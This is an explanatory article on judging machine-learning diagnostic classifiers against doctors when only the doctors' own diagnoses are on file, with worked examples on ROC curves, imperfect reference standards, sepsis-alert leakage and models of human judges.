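# Comparing a machine-learning classifier with human experts when only the experts' past decisions are observed

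## What is being compared, and which data are missing?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. In medicine there are often just two, ill and not ill. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from past cases instead of getting it from a programmer. For about a decade, researchers have compared such programs with physicians on tasks such as reading heart tracings and recognising skin cancer. To count each side's errors, they need to know which patients were really ill. Often the only answers on file are the physicians' own diagnoses, so both the classifier and the physicians are judged by the physicians' answers.

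Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people for one illness. For each person, it stores the patient data, X, which consists of age, symptoms and test results, and the doctor's diagnosis label, D, which is 1 for ill and 0 for not ill. It does not store the outcome, Y, which is 1 if the patient really had the illness and 0 if not, because it never finds out. Patients who are told they don't have the illness rarely report back, and when a treated patient recovers, nobody can be sure that the patient had it.

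X contains only recorded information. The doctor also watched the patient walk in and heard how they described the pain, and none of that may have been recorded. Anything the doctor knows that is not in X is the doctor's private information.

### Counting errors when the outcome is on file

The usual measures of diagnostic performance all assume that Y is available, so for the moment let the clinic have it. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the doctors' diagnoses fall out like this:

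| | Ill (Y = 1) | Not ill (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's diagnosis: ill (D = 1) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Doctor's diagnosis: not ill (D = 0) | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called sensitivity) is the share of ill patients whom the doctors call ill, 80 / 100 = 0.8. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom they call ill, 90 / 900 = 0.1. Medical papers often report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. The formulas are TPR = ΣYD / ΣY and FPR = Σ(1 − Y)D / Σ(1 − Y), where every sum runs over all patients and includes Y.

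Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the doctors classify correctly, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A rule that calls everybody healthy does better on this measure. It is right about all 900 healthy people, so its accuracy is 90%, but it finds nobody who is ill. The rarer the illness, the more accurate this rule becomes. *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning* notes that in cervical screening data where under 5% of samples show the lesions in question, a model that always guesses "negative" is more than 95% accurate. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in Chinese pre-pregnancy check-ups, where doctors' risk ratings predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy, while rating everyone "low risk" would have been 95% accurate.

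The trouble is that accuracy mixes the doctors' skill with the make-up of the patient group. If a share π of the patients is ill, then

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

If the same doctors, with the same TPR and FPR, saw 1,000 patients of whom 500 were ill, their accuracy would become 85%, while that of the call-everybody-healthy rule would drop to 50%. The share of patients diagnosed as ill who really are ill would rise from 47% (80 of 170) in the original clinic to 89% (400 of 450). This matters in practice because studies that companies submit for regulatory approval commonly have about 50% ill patients, according to Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists. TPR and FPR do not change with the share of ill patients, which is the main reason for reporting them as a pair.

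Now for the model. Most classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They compute from X an estimated risk between 0 and 1, and somebody then chooses a cutoff, the risk above which a patient counts as ill. An invented model for the clinic might behave as follows:

| Cutoff | Ill patients above it (of 100) | Healthy patients above it (of 900) | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
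| 0.5 | 50 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 93.2% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 90.8% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 270 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 72.5% |

The cutoff with the best accuracy misses half of the ill. Which cutoff is sensible depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. For a patient whose risk is p, a diagnosis of "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and a diagnosis of "not ill" costs p times the cost of a missed illness. The first is the cheaper choice whenever

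p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness).

Feng and colleagues derive the same threshold from a general cost table. The cutoff should be 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.2 if a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.05 if it is nineteen times as bad. Doctors face the same trade-off, and two doctors who agree completely about a patient's risk can still record different diagnoses because one worries more about missing an illness.

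Because people disagree about how serious each kind of error is, researchers usually show a model's performance at every cutoff. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the cutoff moves from high to low. For the invented model, it starts at (0, 0), where nobody is classified as ill, passes through (0.02, 0.50), (0.08, 0.80) and (0.30, 0.95), and ends at (1, 1), where everybody is. Random guessing produces the diagonal between these endpoints.

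The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses this to one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinic has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model only sorts patients into the four risk bands created by its three cutoffs, the ill patient is in the higher band in 78,390 pairs, and the two share a band in 8,640, which count half. The AUC is therefore 82,710 / 90,000, or about 0.92. AUC is useful for ranking models, though Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in it has little direct clinical meaning. Part of the area comes from cutoffs that no clinic would use.

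Unlike the model, the doctors have no ROC curve, because they recorded only a yes or a no and not their cutoffs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* that a variable with only two values yields a single pair of TPR and FPR. For the clinic, the doctors' point lies at an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.2, the model finds as many ill patients as the doctors do, with 72 false alarms compared with their 90. This gap is easy to overinterpret because the doctors' point pools decisions made with different cutoffs, but the counts themselves are reliable because they are based on Y.

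### What is left when the outcome is not on file

For the pre-pregnancy check-ups, the researchers had both the doctor's rating and the outcome of the birth that followed. Everything in the two tables above can therefore be calculated in a spreadsheet, and the remaining difficulties concern interpretation.

Far more often, the data contain one diagnosis per patient and no outcome. Without the outcome Y, the first table is reduced to its right-hand margin, which shows 170 diagnoses of illness and 830 of no illness. The four cell counts (80, 90, 20 and 810) are unknown, and so is the total of 100 ill patients. The data would be the same if 170 patients were ill and the doctors had diagnosed every patient correctly.

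Some datasets record several doctors' opinions on each patient but still no outcome. They let us measure how often doctors agree, which is different from how often they are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses "oracle accuracy" for the match with the unobserved truth, and remarks that many earlier benchmarks had confused it with the match between a model and its human labellers. Suppose the clinic has a second doctor with the same TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.1. If the two doctors err independently, they agree on about 806 of the 1,000 patients. If they err on exactly the same patients, perhaps because they trained under the same professor, they agree on all 1,000. Each doctor's accuracy is 89% in both cases.

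HealthBench, a benchmark that grades chatbots' answers to health questions, tests its automatic grader against clinicians' opinions. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined this test and found that 27,773 of its examples had opinions from exactly two clinicians each and nothing else to check those opinions against.

### Two models from the same records

The missing column also determines which model a clinic can build. An outcome-trained model learns to predict Y from X. A decision-trained model learns to predict D from X, so it imitates the doctors. Both can use the same algorithm and patient data, and both output a number between 0 and 1, but the number means something different in each case. Suppose 50 patients have the same entries in X, the doctors diagnosed 30 of them, and 10 of the 50 were actually ill. A well-fitted outcome-trained model gives each patient a score of 0.2,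 and a well-fitted decision-trained model gives each a score of 0.6. Over the whole clinic, the average score would be 0.10 for the outcome-trained model and 0.17 for the decision-trained model, matching the 100 ill patients and the 170 diagnoses.

A clinic that never observes Y can only build a classifier that imitates the experts, and what the classifier learns depends on who labelled the data. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses counting plasma cells in bone marrow samples, a task on which experienced specialists disagree. If one person labels the cells, the model learns that person's version of the standard. If several people label them and the majority label is used, the labels no longer show which cells were borderline.

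A study can train a model on one kind of label and test it against another. For example, a hospital could train a model on diagnoses and test it on outcomes, if it had them for a few hundred patients. The answer a study treats as correct in the test is its reference standard, which *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test* defines as the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present. That method may be no more than a doctor's opinion.

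### Why the outcome goes missing, and what depends on it

Some outcomes are missing because they are expensive or invasive to establish. A biopsy can settle whether a breast lesion is malignant, but doctors don't biopsy every woman whose mammogram looks normal. Other outcomes become known only years after the diagnosis. For some questions, there may be no outcome to observe. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a tool that estimates a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists make this judgment by comparing the X-ray with an atlas, but several atlases are in use and further tests are unlikely to make the answer more certain. Statisticians have long studied how to evaluate tests under these conditions, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) updates an earlier review of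 the methods.

AI research has mostly used whatever labels were available. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of programs that detect inflammation at the root of a tooth. Of these, 33 counted a human reading of the same image the program received as the correct answer, and only eight used an independent reference. The search was not designed to represent the whole literature, but the pattern also appears outside dentistry. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of 789 language-model evaluations nominally about treatment relied on guidelines or human opinion.

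Whether a program may replace or overrule a physician depends on this comparison. Lebovitz and colleagues spent eleven months observing an American hospital where senior radiologists were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. One radiologist wanted to know when a tool becomes "better than what we would do on our own". All five tools had high reported accuracy, measured against experts' labels, but they disappointed in the hospital's own trials, which also relied largely on its radiologists' opinions.

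*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) used data on both diagnoses and outcomes, and its procedure marked 135 of 367 doctors for replacement by the algorithm. By contrast, Gitau cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should stay with humans, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of diagnostic systems. A hospital that follows both still has to tell its doctors what to do when the program disagrees with them, so it needs some idea of which is more often right.

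## What does a score against the doctors' own diagnoses measure?

A researcher at the clinic wants to test a classifier but has only the doctors' diagnoses on file. She uses them as the answer key, so the classifier earns a point whenever it matches the doctor. Suppose the classifier is always right about who is ill. Of the 170 patients the doctors diagnosed, it calls only 80 ill, because the other 90 are healthy. Of the 830 the doctors cleared, it calls 20 ill, because the doctors missed them. It therefore scores 890 out of 1,000, while a second classifier that copies the doctors scores 1,000.

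| Classifier | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong about the illness | 0.89 | 80 / 170 = 0.47 | 20 / 830 = 0.024 |
| Exact copy of the doctors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Scored against the doctors' diagnoses, the flawless classifier loses a point for each patient the doctors misdiagnosed and for no others, so its accuracy of 0.89 is the doctors' own accuracy. The classifier that copies the doctors misdiagnoses 110 of the 1,000 patients but gets a perfect score.

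These scores measure how well a classifier agrees with the doctors. The doctors always agree with themselves, so their point on the ROC plot is at an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1, which represents perfect diagnosis. A classifier can at best match them. Xu and colleagues remark that treating human labels as the truth implicitly assumes that humans are superior to any model trained on those labels.

For studies that compare a new diagnostic test with something other than a reference standard, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". The calculations are the same. The guidance also warns that two tests can agree well and both be poor.

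The FDA lets medical opinion and practice decide what counts as a reference standard. Under the rule, a study may therefore still report its agreement figures as sensitivity and specificity if specialists regard their own reading as the best available method. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) argues that this practice can mislead and calls such figures "apparent" sensitivity and specificity. The apparent TPR is the share of *diagnosed* patients the model classifies as ill, and the apparent FPR is the share of *cleared* patients it classifies as ill.

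### Why diagnoses alone cannot rank the model and the doctors

Perhaps the researcher could still work out from the file who is more often right. Let M be the model's yes-or-no answer for a patient. Where M and D agree, the model and the doctor are both right or both wrong, so these patients add nothing to the difference between their accuracies. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. If the model is right in a share q of the disagreements, the doctor is right in the remaining 1 − q, and so

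accuracy of model − accuracy of doctor = P(M ≠ D) × (q − (1 − q)) = P(M ≠ D) × (2q − 1).

The file shows how often the two disagree. It contains no information about q, which depends on the outcomes.

For example, the invented model calls 152 patients ill at its cutoff of 0.2. The second column of the next table shows what the researcher can count. The other two columns show what the truth could be in two cases that fit the same file, each with 100 ill patients.

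| Group of patients | Number on file | Of these ill, if the model is better | Of these ill, if the doctors are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say ill | 110 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the model says ill | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the doctor says ill | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Both say not ill | 788 | 10 | 10 |

The diagnoses and model outputs are the same in the third and last columns, but the accuracy comparison reverses. In the third column, the model is right about 60 of the 102 disputed patients, made up of 10 ill patients whom only the model diagnosed and 50 healthy patients whom only the doctor diagnosed. Its accuracy is 90.8% and the doctors' is 89.0%, and the formula gives the same gap, 0.102 × (2 × 60/102 − 1) = 0.018. In the last column, the model is right about only 40 disputed patients, and the doctors are more accurate, at 91.0% against 88.8%. They also have a higher TPR, 0.90 against 0.70, and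 a slightly lower FPR.

The value of q can be as low as 0 or as high as 1. It is 0 if every patient's outcome equals the doctor's diagnosis, and 1 if every outcome equals the model's answer. The patient data X cannot rule out either case, because the file shows only how often each entry in X goes with a diagnosis, not how often it goes with the illness. A larger sample would estimate the 110, 42, 60 and 788 more precisely but would not help fill in the last two columns. In statistical terms, the ranking is not identified. The FDA likewise says that agreement is poor both when the new test is better than the old method and when it is worse, and that there is "no statistical solution" to telling which.

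Since q lies between 0 and 1, the model's accuracy and the doctors' can differ by at most their disagreement rate, which is 10.2 percentage points in this file. A model that matches the doctors on 99% of patients is therefore within one point of their accuracy. A one-point gap can still matter when the illness is rare. It is ten patients in 1,000, and if all ten are ill, they are a tenth of the clinic's 100 ill patients.

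Outside knowledge narrows the possibilities, though often by less than one would hope. Suppose an earlier study had established that these doctors have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. Obradović works out the smallest range of true performance that is compatible with such knowledge and with the observed agreement. It starts by recovering the share of ill patients:

π = (P(D = 1) − FPR of doctors) / (TPR of doctors − FPR of doctors) = (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10.

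So 80 of the 170 diagnosed patients are ill, and 20 of the 830 cleared ones. The model called 110 of the diagnosed patients ill. Between 20 and 80 of those 110 are truly ill, because the diagnosed group contains 90 healthy patients and 80 ill ones. The model also called 42 cleared patients ill, of whom between 0 and 20 are truly ill. Its true TPR is therefore between 0.20 and 1.00, and its accuracy is between 78.8% and 94.8%. The doctors' accuracy of 89% is inside that range. Even knowing the doctors' error rates exactly does not settle whether the model is better than they are in this example.

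The calculation allows the new test to outperform the reference, which is impossible when a study assumes the reference is perfect. Obradović gives an example with a reference whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The two tests agree on 90% of patients. Only the new test is positive in 5%, and only the reference is positive in the other 5%. The new test's true sensitivity and specificity could then range from 0.8 each to 1 each.

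### What mistakes in the answer key do to the score

The file doesn't show whether the model or the doctors are more accurate. The doctors' mistakes can raise or lower the model's score, depending on whether the model makes the same mistakes.

Start with errors that are independent. This means that among the ill, the model is just as likely to catch a patient whom the doctors missed as one whom they diagnosed, and that the same holds for false alarms among the healthy. Let v be the share of diagnosed patients who are really ill, and w the share of cleared patients who are really ill:

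v = π × TPR_D / (π × TPR_D + (1 − π) × FPR_D)

w = π × (1 − TPR_D) / (π × (1 − TPR_D) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR_D)),

where the subscript D marks the doctors' rates. The diagnosed group is then a mixture of v ill and 1 − v healthy patients, and the model's scores are

apparent TPR = v × TPR + (1 − v) × FPR

apparent FPR = w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR.

The apparent TPR and apparent FPR are both weighted averages of the model's true TPR and true FPR, so they lie between the true rates. If the model does better than guessing, independent errors in the doctors' diagnoses make its TPR look too low and its FPR too high. In the clinic, the weight on the true TPR is v = 80/170 = 0.47 for the apparent TPR and w = 20/830 = 0.024 for the apparent FPR. A model with a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.08 would therefore get an apparent TPR of 0.42 and an apparent FPR of 0.097.

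The weight v depends on how common the illness is. If half the clinic's patients were ill, v would be 0.89 and the model's apparent TPR would rise to 0.72, even though the model and the doctors were unchanged. Foody (2023) stresses in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that TPR and FPR are independent of the share of ill patients only if the answer key is perfect.

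The model and the doctor may instead share errors. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* describes the overlap between two tests with one term for the ill and one for the healthy. The term for the ill, c₁, is the share of ill patients whom both the model and the doctor call ill, minus the product of their two TPRs. The term for the healthy, c₀, is the share of healthy patients whom both call ill, minus the product of their two FPRs. Compared with the independent case, the share of all patients whom both call ill is higher by e = π × c₁ + (1 − π) × c₀. The apparent TPR therefore goes up by e / P(D = 1), and the apparent FPR goes down by e / P(D = 0).

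The effect is large, as the following table shows. In every row, the model's true TPR is 0.80 and its true FPR is 0.08, the doctors' are 0.80 and 0.10, and only the overlap changes.

| Overlap between model and doctors | Patients both call ill | Apparent TPR | Apparent FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 60 | 0.35 | 0.111 |
| Independent errors | 71 | 0.42 | 0.097 |
| As in the clinic's file | 110 | 0.65 | 0.051 |
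| As large as possible | 152 | 0.89 | 0 |

Moderate sharing still understates this model's TPR, and heavy sharing overstates it. Scores against the clinic's file can also lead a researcher to choose this model over a flawless classifier. When the model is better than the doctors, as in the third column of the earlier table, it matches them on 89.8% of patients, while the flawless classifier matches them on 89.0%.

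Some shared errors should be expected, because model errors and doctor errors rarely fall on patients at random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that decades of research in other fields found structure in labelling mistakes, with some cases harder than others and some annotators less reliable, whereas much of the machine-learning literature treats these mistakes as pure noise. A blurred scan, for example, can mislead both a radiologist and a program. A model trained on doctors' decisions can also pick up their errors from its labels. Foody likewise considers independent errors an impossible assumption in many studies, especially when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon.

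In one of Foody's simulations, the classifier is no better than a coin toss, with a TPR and an FPR of 0.5. The reference is wrong in 30% of cases, and the classifier is also wrong in all of those cases. With 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, the classifier would have an apparent TPR of 0.8 and an apparent FPR of 0.2, which many readers would call a good result.

A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows the same thing with a milder overlap. The reference in this example finds only half of the typhoid cases and gives no false positives. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, and 96% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with typhoid.

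In one real example, makers of rapid Covid-19 antigen tests had to compare them with laboratory PCR tests, which sometimes miss infections because the swab picked up no virus. A rapid test on a swab from the same place will probably miss the same person. In the final results of the authorisation study for one widely used rapid test, BinaxNOW, the apparent false negative rate was 15.4%. Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and calculated that the true rate must have been between 20% and 23.9%.

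If the errors were independent and the reference's error rates known, one could solve the two equations above for the true TPR and FPR. Statisticians have had the algebra since the 1960s, and *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* fully derives correction formulas that build on it. Applied to the clinic's file with the doctors' true rates, the independent-errors correction gives the model a TPR of 1.35. A rate above 1 is impossible, so the researcher would at least notice that the assumption had failed. If the errors overlapped less, she might get a plausible number that is wrong. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several correction methods on simulated tests with dependent errors, and all of them performed poorly.

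It is safer to report a range of scores. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) did this for a practice that is spreading in radiology. Hospitals have too many scans for experts to relabel, so a language model extracts labels from the radiologists' written reports, and these labels serve as the answer key for an image classifier. The study simulated 10,000 cases, gave the extracted labels a sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%, and computed the classifier's apparent performance in the best and worst cases. In the best case, the classifier and the labels agree as often as their error rates allow, and in the worst case they agree as rarely as possible.

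For a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% and an illness that affects 10% of patients, the widest gap between the best and worst apparent sensitivity was 37 points. It occurred with labels of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, where the classifier's apparent sensitivity can be anywhere from 63% to 100%. Even a perfect classifier has an apparent sensitivity of only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or about 53%, if the labels catch every ill patient but wrongly mark 10% of the healthy ones. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for labels that wrongly mark 5%, but the formula gives 69% in that case.) When an illness is rare, false alarms in the labels cause most of the error, because there are so many healthy patients that a small fraction of them can outnumber the ill.

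Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting and found that apparent performance usually fell below the truth. This happens because their set-up draws the classifier's errors and the labels' errors independently, which they list as a limitation. The result should not reassure anyone whose classifier learned from the same kind of report. If a radiologist overlooks a certain type of lesion, the report and the label extracted from it both omit the lesion, and a classifier trained on many such reports will tend to overlook it too. The score a study reports would then be closer to the best-case figure, and the true performance would be lower.

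### What an ROC curve drawn against diagnoses shows

The same researcher can also draw a full ROC curve with D as the answer key, plotting the apparent TPR against the apparent FPR at each cutoff. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diagnosed patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cleared one. This area measures how well the score predicts the doctors' decisions.

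A high area under the curve for a model trained on the doctors' decisions means that X contains most of the information that drove those decisions and that the doctors used it fairly consistently. A hospital could use such a model to forecast its workload or to spot a diagnosis that departs from its usual practice.

The area may be low because the doctors used private information, such as how the patient walked in. They may also have used different cutoffs, and a model without data on who was on duty cannot determine which one applied. Or they may have been inconsistent. Of the 50 patients with identical entries in X, the doctors diagnosed 30, and no classifier that uses only X can separate them from the other 20.

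None of this shows whether the doctors were right. If a clinic diagnosed everybody over 60 and nobody else, a model that had the patients' ages would reach an area under the curve of 1 against these diagnoses, however useless they were. The flawless classifier from the beginning gives only a yes or a no, so its curve consists of two straight lines through its single point, and its area against the clinic's diagnoses is (1 + 0.47 − 0.024) / 2, or 0.72. A model trained on the doctors' decisions might well reach 0.9 on the same data, but the higher score would show only that it imitates the doctors better.

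The doctors' point on this plot is also uninformative, because it is always in the top left corner. Published plots in which the doctors fall below a classifier's curve must therefore use a different answer key, such as a panel's opinion or, as in the pre-pregnancy data of Feng and colleagues, the recorded outcome of the birth.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's suspicion

A study can repeat the mistake even if its labels aren't diagnoses, because other parts of the records also reflect doctors' opinions. The best-documented example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment works better when it starts early, so hospitals want a program that warns staff before they notice anything themselves. One of the most common in the United States, made by the hospital record software company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes from whatever the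 patient's record contains at that moment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the program on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. To decide which stays counted as sepsis, they combined two official definitions that a computer can check against the record. They then looked up when the staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement, any of which pointed to sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the definition. They gave each stay the program's highest score up to a chosen moment and counted a score of six or more as an alert, as the wards did.

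| Scores included | AUC | Septic stays with an alert | Alerts that were really sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that pointed to sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The program looks good in the first row, but in the last row it does no better than chance, since 5% of its alerts were correct and 5% of all stays involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the program's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The program's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its score can rise because a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics for a suspected infection.

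Besides the lost hints, thinner records early in a stay may explain part of the drop. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, less than the Epic program's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Thin records seem to explain a good part of the decline, and reliance on doctors' actions some of the rest. The study covers one hospital, and an order for a lactate test is only a rough sign that a doctor was thinking of sepsis. Epic replied, through Becker's, that other organisations had published evidence that the program had a positive impact in clinical use. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how quickly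 septic patients received antibiotics.

The labels have the same problem as the inputs. One of the two official definitions in the Michigan study, the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts a patient as infected only if the patient had a blood culture and a course of antibiotics, so it excludes anyone whom no doctor suspected of infection. A label's time stamp can also mislead. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians at three medical centres vignettes from eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many prediction models use as their training label. A program that raised an alarm three hours before the label would get credit for an early warning, even though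 these clinicians would on average have started antibiotics four hours before the alarm.

Predicting something that no doctor's opinion can alter, such as whether the patient dies, may not avoid these problems. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a neural network could predict that kind of outcome from doctors' actions, without laboratory values, vital signs or notes. It used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The network received basic facts about the patient and the hospital, plus the items billed on the first day. A bill shows that somebody ordered a test for heart damage, but not the result.

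| Outcome | AUC from first-day bills | AUC of published model with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is loose, because the published models came from two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas the billing network had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The full record does improve performance in all three rows, but a program that knows only what the staff did achieves most of it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues ask whether such models are inferring their predictions from clinicians' behavior. A high AUC against real outcomes can therefore come in large part from the doctors the model is supposed to help. They propose their figures as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone claims that it can guide decisions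 about individual patients.

They also describe how such a model could go wrong on a ward. A doctor orders a test because she fears a dangerous condition, the result comes back normal, and she rules the condition out. The model has learned that patients who get this test often do badly, so it may still report a high risk. If she treats the warning as independent evidence, she may order more tests to explain it, although it came from her own earlier order.

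## Can a model trained to copy doctors diagnose better than they do?

A model trained only on doctors' decisions can diagnose more accurately than the doctors. Suppose a doctor has a sensible rule for weighing test results but applies it inconsistently because she is sometimes tired or rushed. A model fitted to several hundred of her diagnoses learns the rule, which influenced all of them, but misses most of her lapses because they follow no pattern. It then applies the rule consistently to every patient.

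Whether the copy is better than the doctor depends on how good her rule is and whether her departures from it were lapses or good judgments about unusual patients. A clinic cannot learn either from her diagnoses alone, so without outcome data it cannot check whether its copy is better. The evidence that copies can outperform doctors comes from studies that had something other than the doctors' diagnoses to check against.

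### Psychologists' models of judges

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and concluded that the formulas led to better decisions. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), drew the same conclusion from later research. These formulas are usually trained on outcomes, though, and a clinic without outcome data cannot build a model that way.

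Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether models trained to copy clinical psychologists could diagnose better than the psychologists did. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine psychologists had rated every patient from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduces that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to fit it. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the regression's predictions each correlated with the diagnoses.

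| Source of the rating | Correlation with the patients' diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But the gain was small, and averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings improved accuracy more than copying a single psychologist did.

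The patients' diagnoses were the opinions of clinicians at the institutions that treated them, so the study shows only that a model can agree with this separate group of clinicians better than the doctors it copied did.

Psychologists call this technique judgmental bootstrapping because it tries to improve on a judge's decisions using only those decisions. It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data. In 1971, Robyn Dawes modeled one graduate admissions committee's decisions about 111 applicants. The model's correlation with the students' later performance was 0.06 higher than the committee's, but faculty had rated that performance, so it was also a matter of opinion.

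### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the gain with an equation from research on the "lens model", a theory in which a person perceives the outcome only through a set of cues, such as symptoms or test scores. It splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

- r is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
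- Rₑ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that predicts them best.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that predicts *them* best. This second weighted sum is the model of the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues as the outcome does.
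- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the weighted sums fail to predict. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from her own rule in the right direction.

The equation holds because regression leftovers are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues. The judgments and the outcomes can therefore be correlated only through their weighted sums, which gives the first term, and through their leftovers, which gives the second.

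The model of the judge has no leftovers, so its accuracy is simply G × Rₑ. Compared with the judge, it gains by removing the factor Rₛ from the first term and loses the whole second term. It is the more accurate of the two when

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Suppose a doctor has G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.8. If C is 0, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50, and her model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.13 to her accuracy, raising it to 0.63, the same as the model's. With any higher C, she would be more accurate than the model.

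For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model gained 0.07 from perfect consistency but lost about 0.05 because the psychologists' departures from their own rules were slightly better than chance. The average of the 29 ratings was more consistent (Rₛ = 0.89) because most individual lapses cancelled out. Copying the average therefore removed little error, and the copy did slightly worse than the average itself because it lost the useful departures measured by C, which was 0.13.

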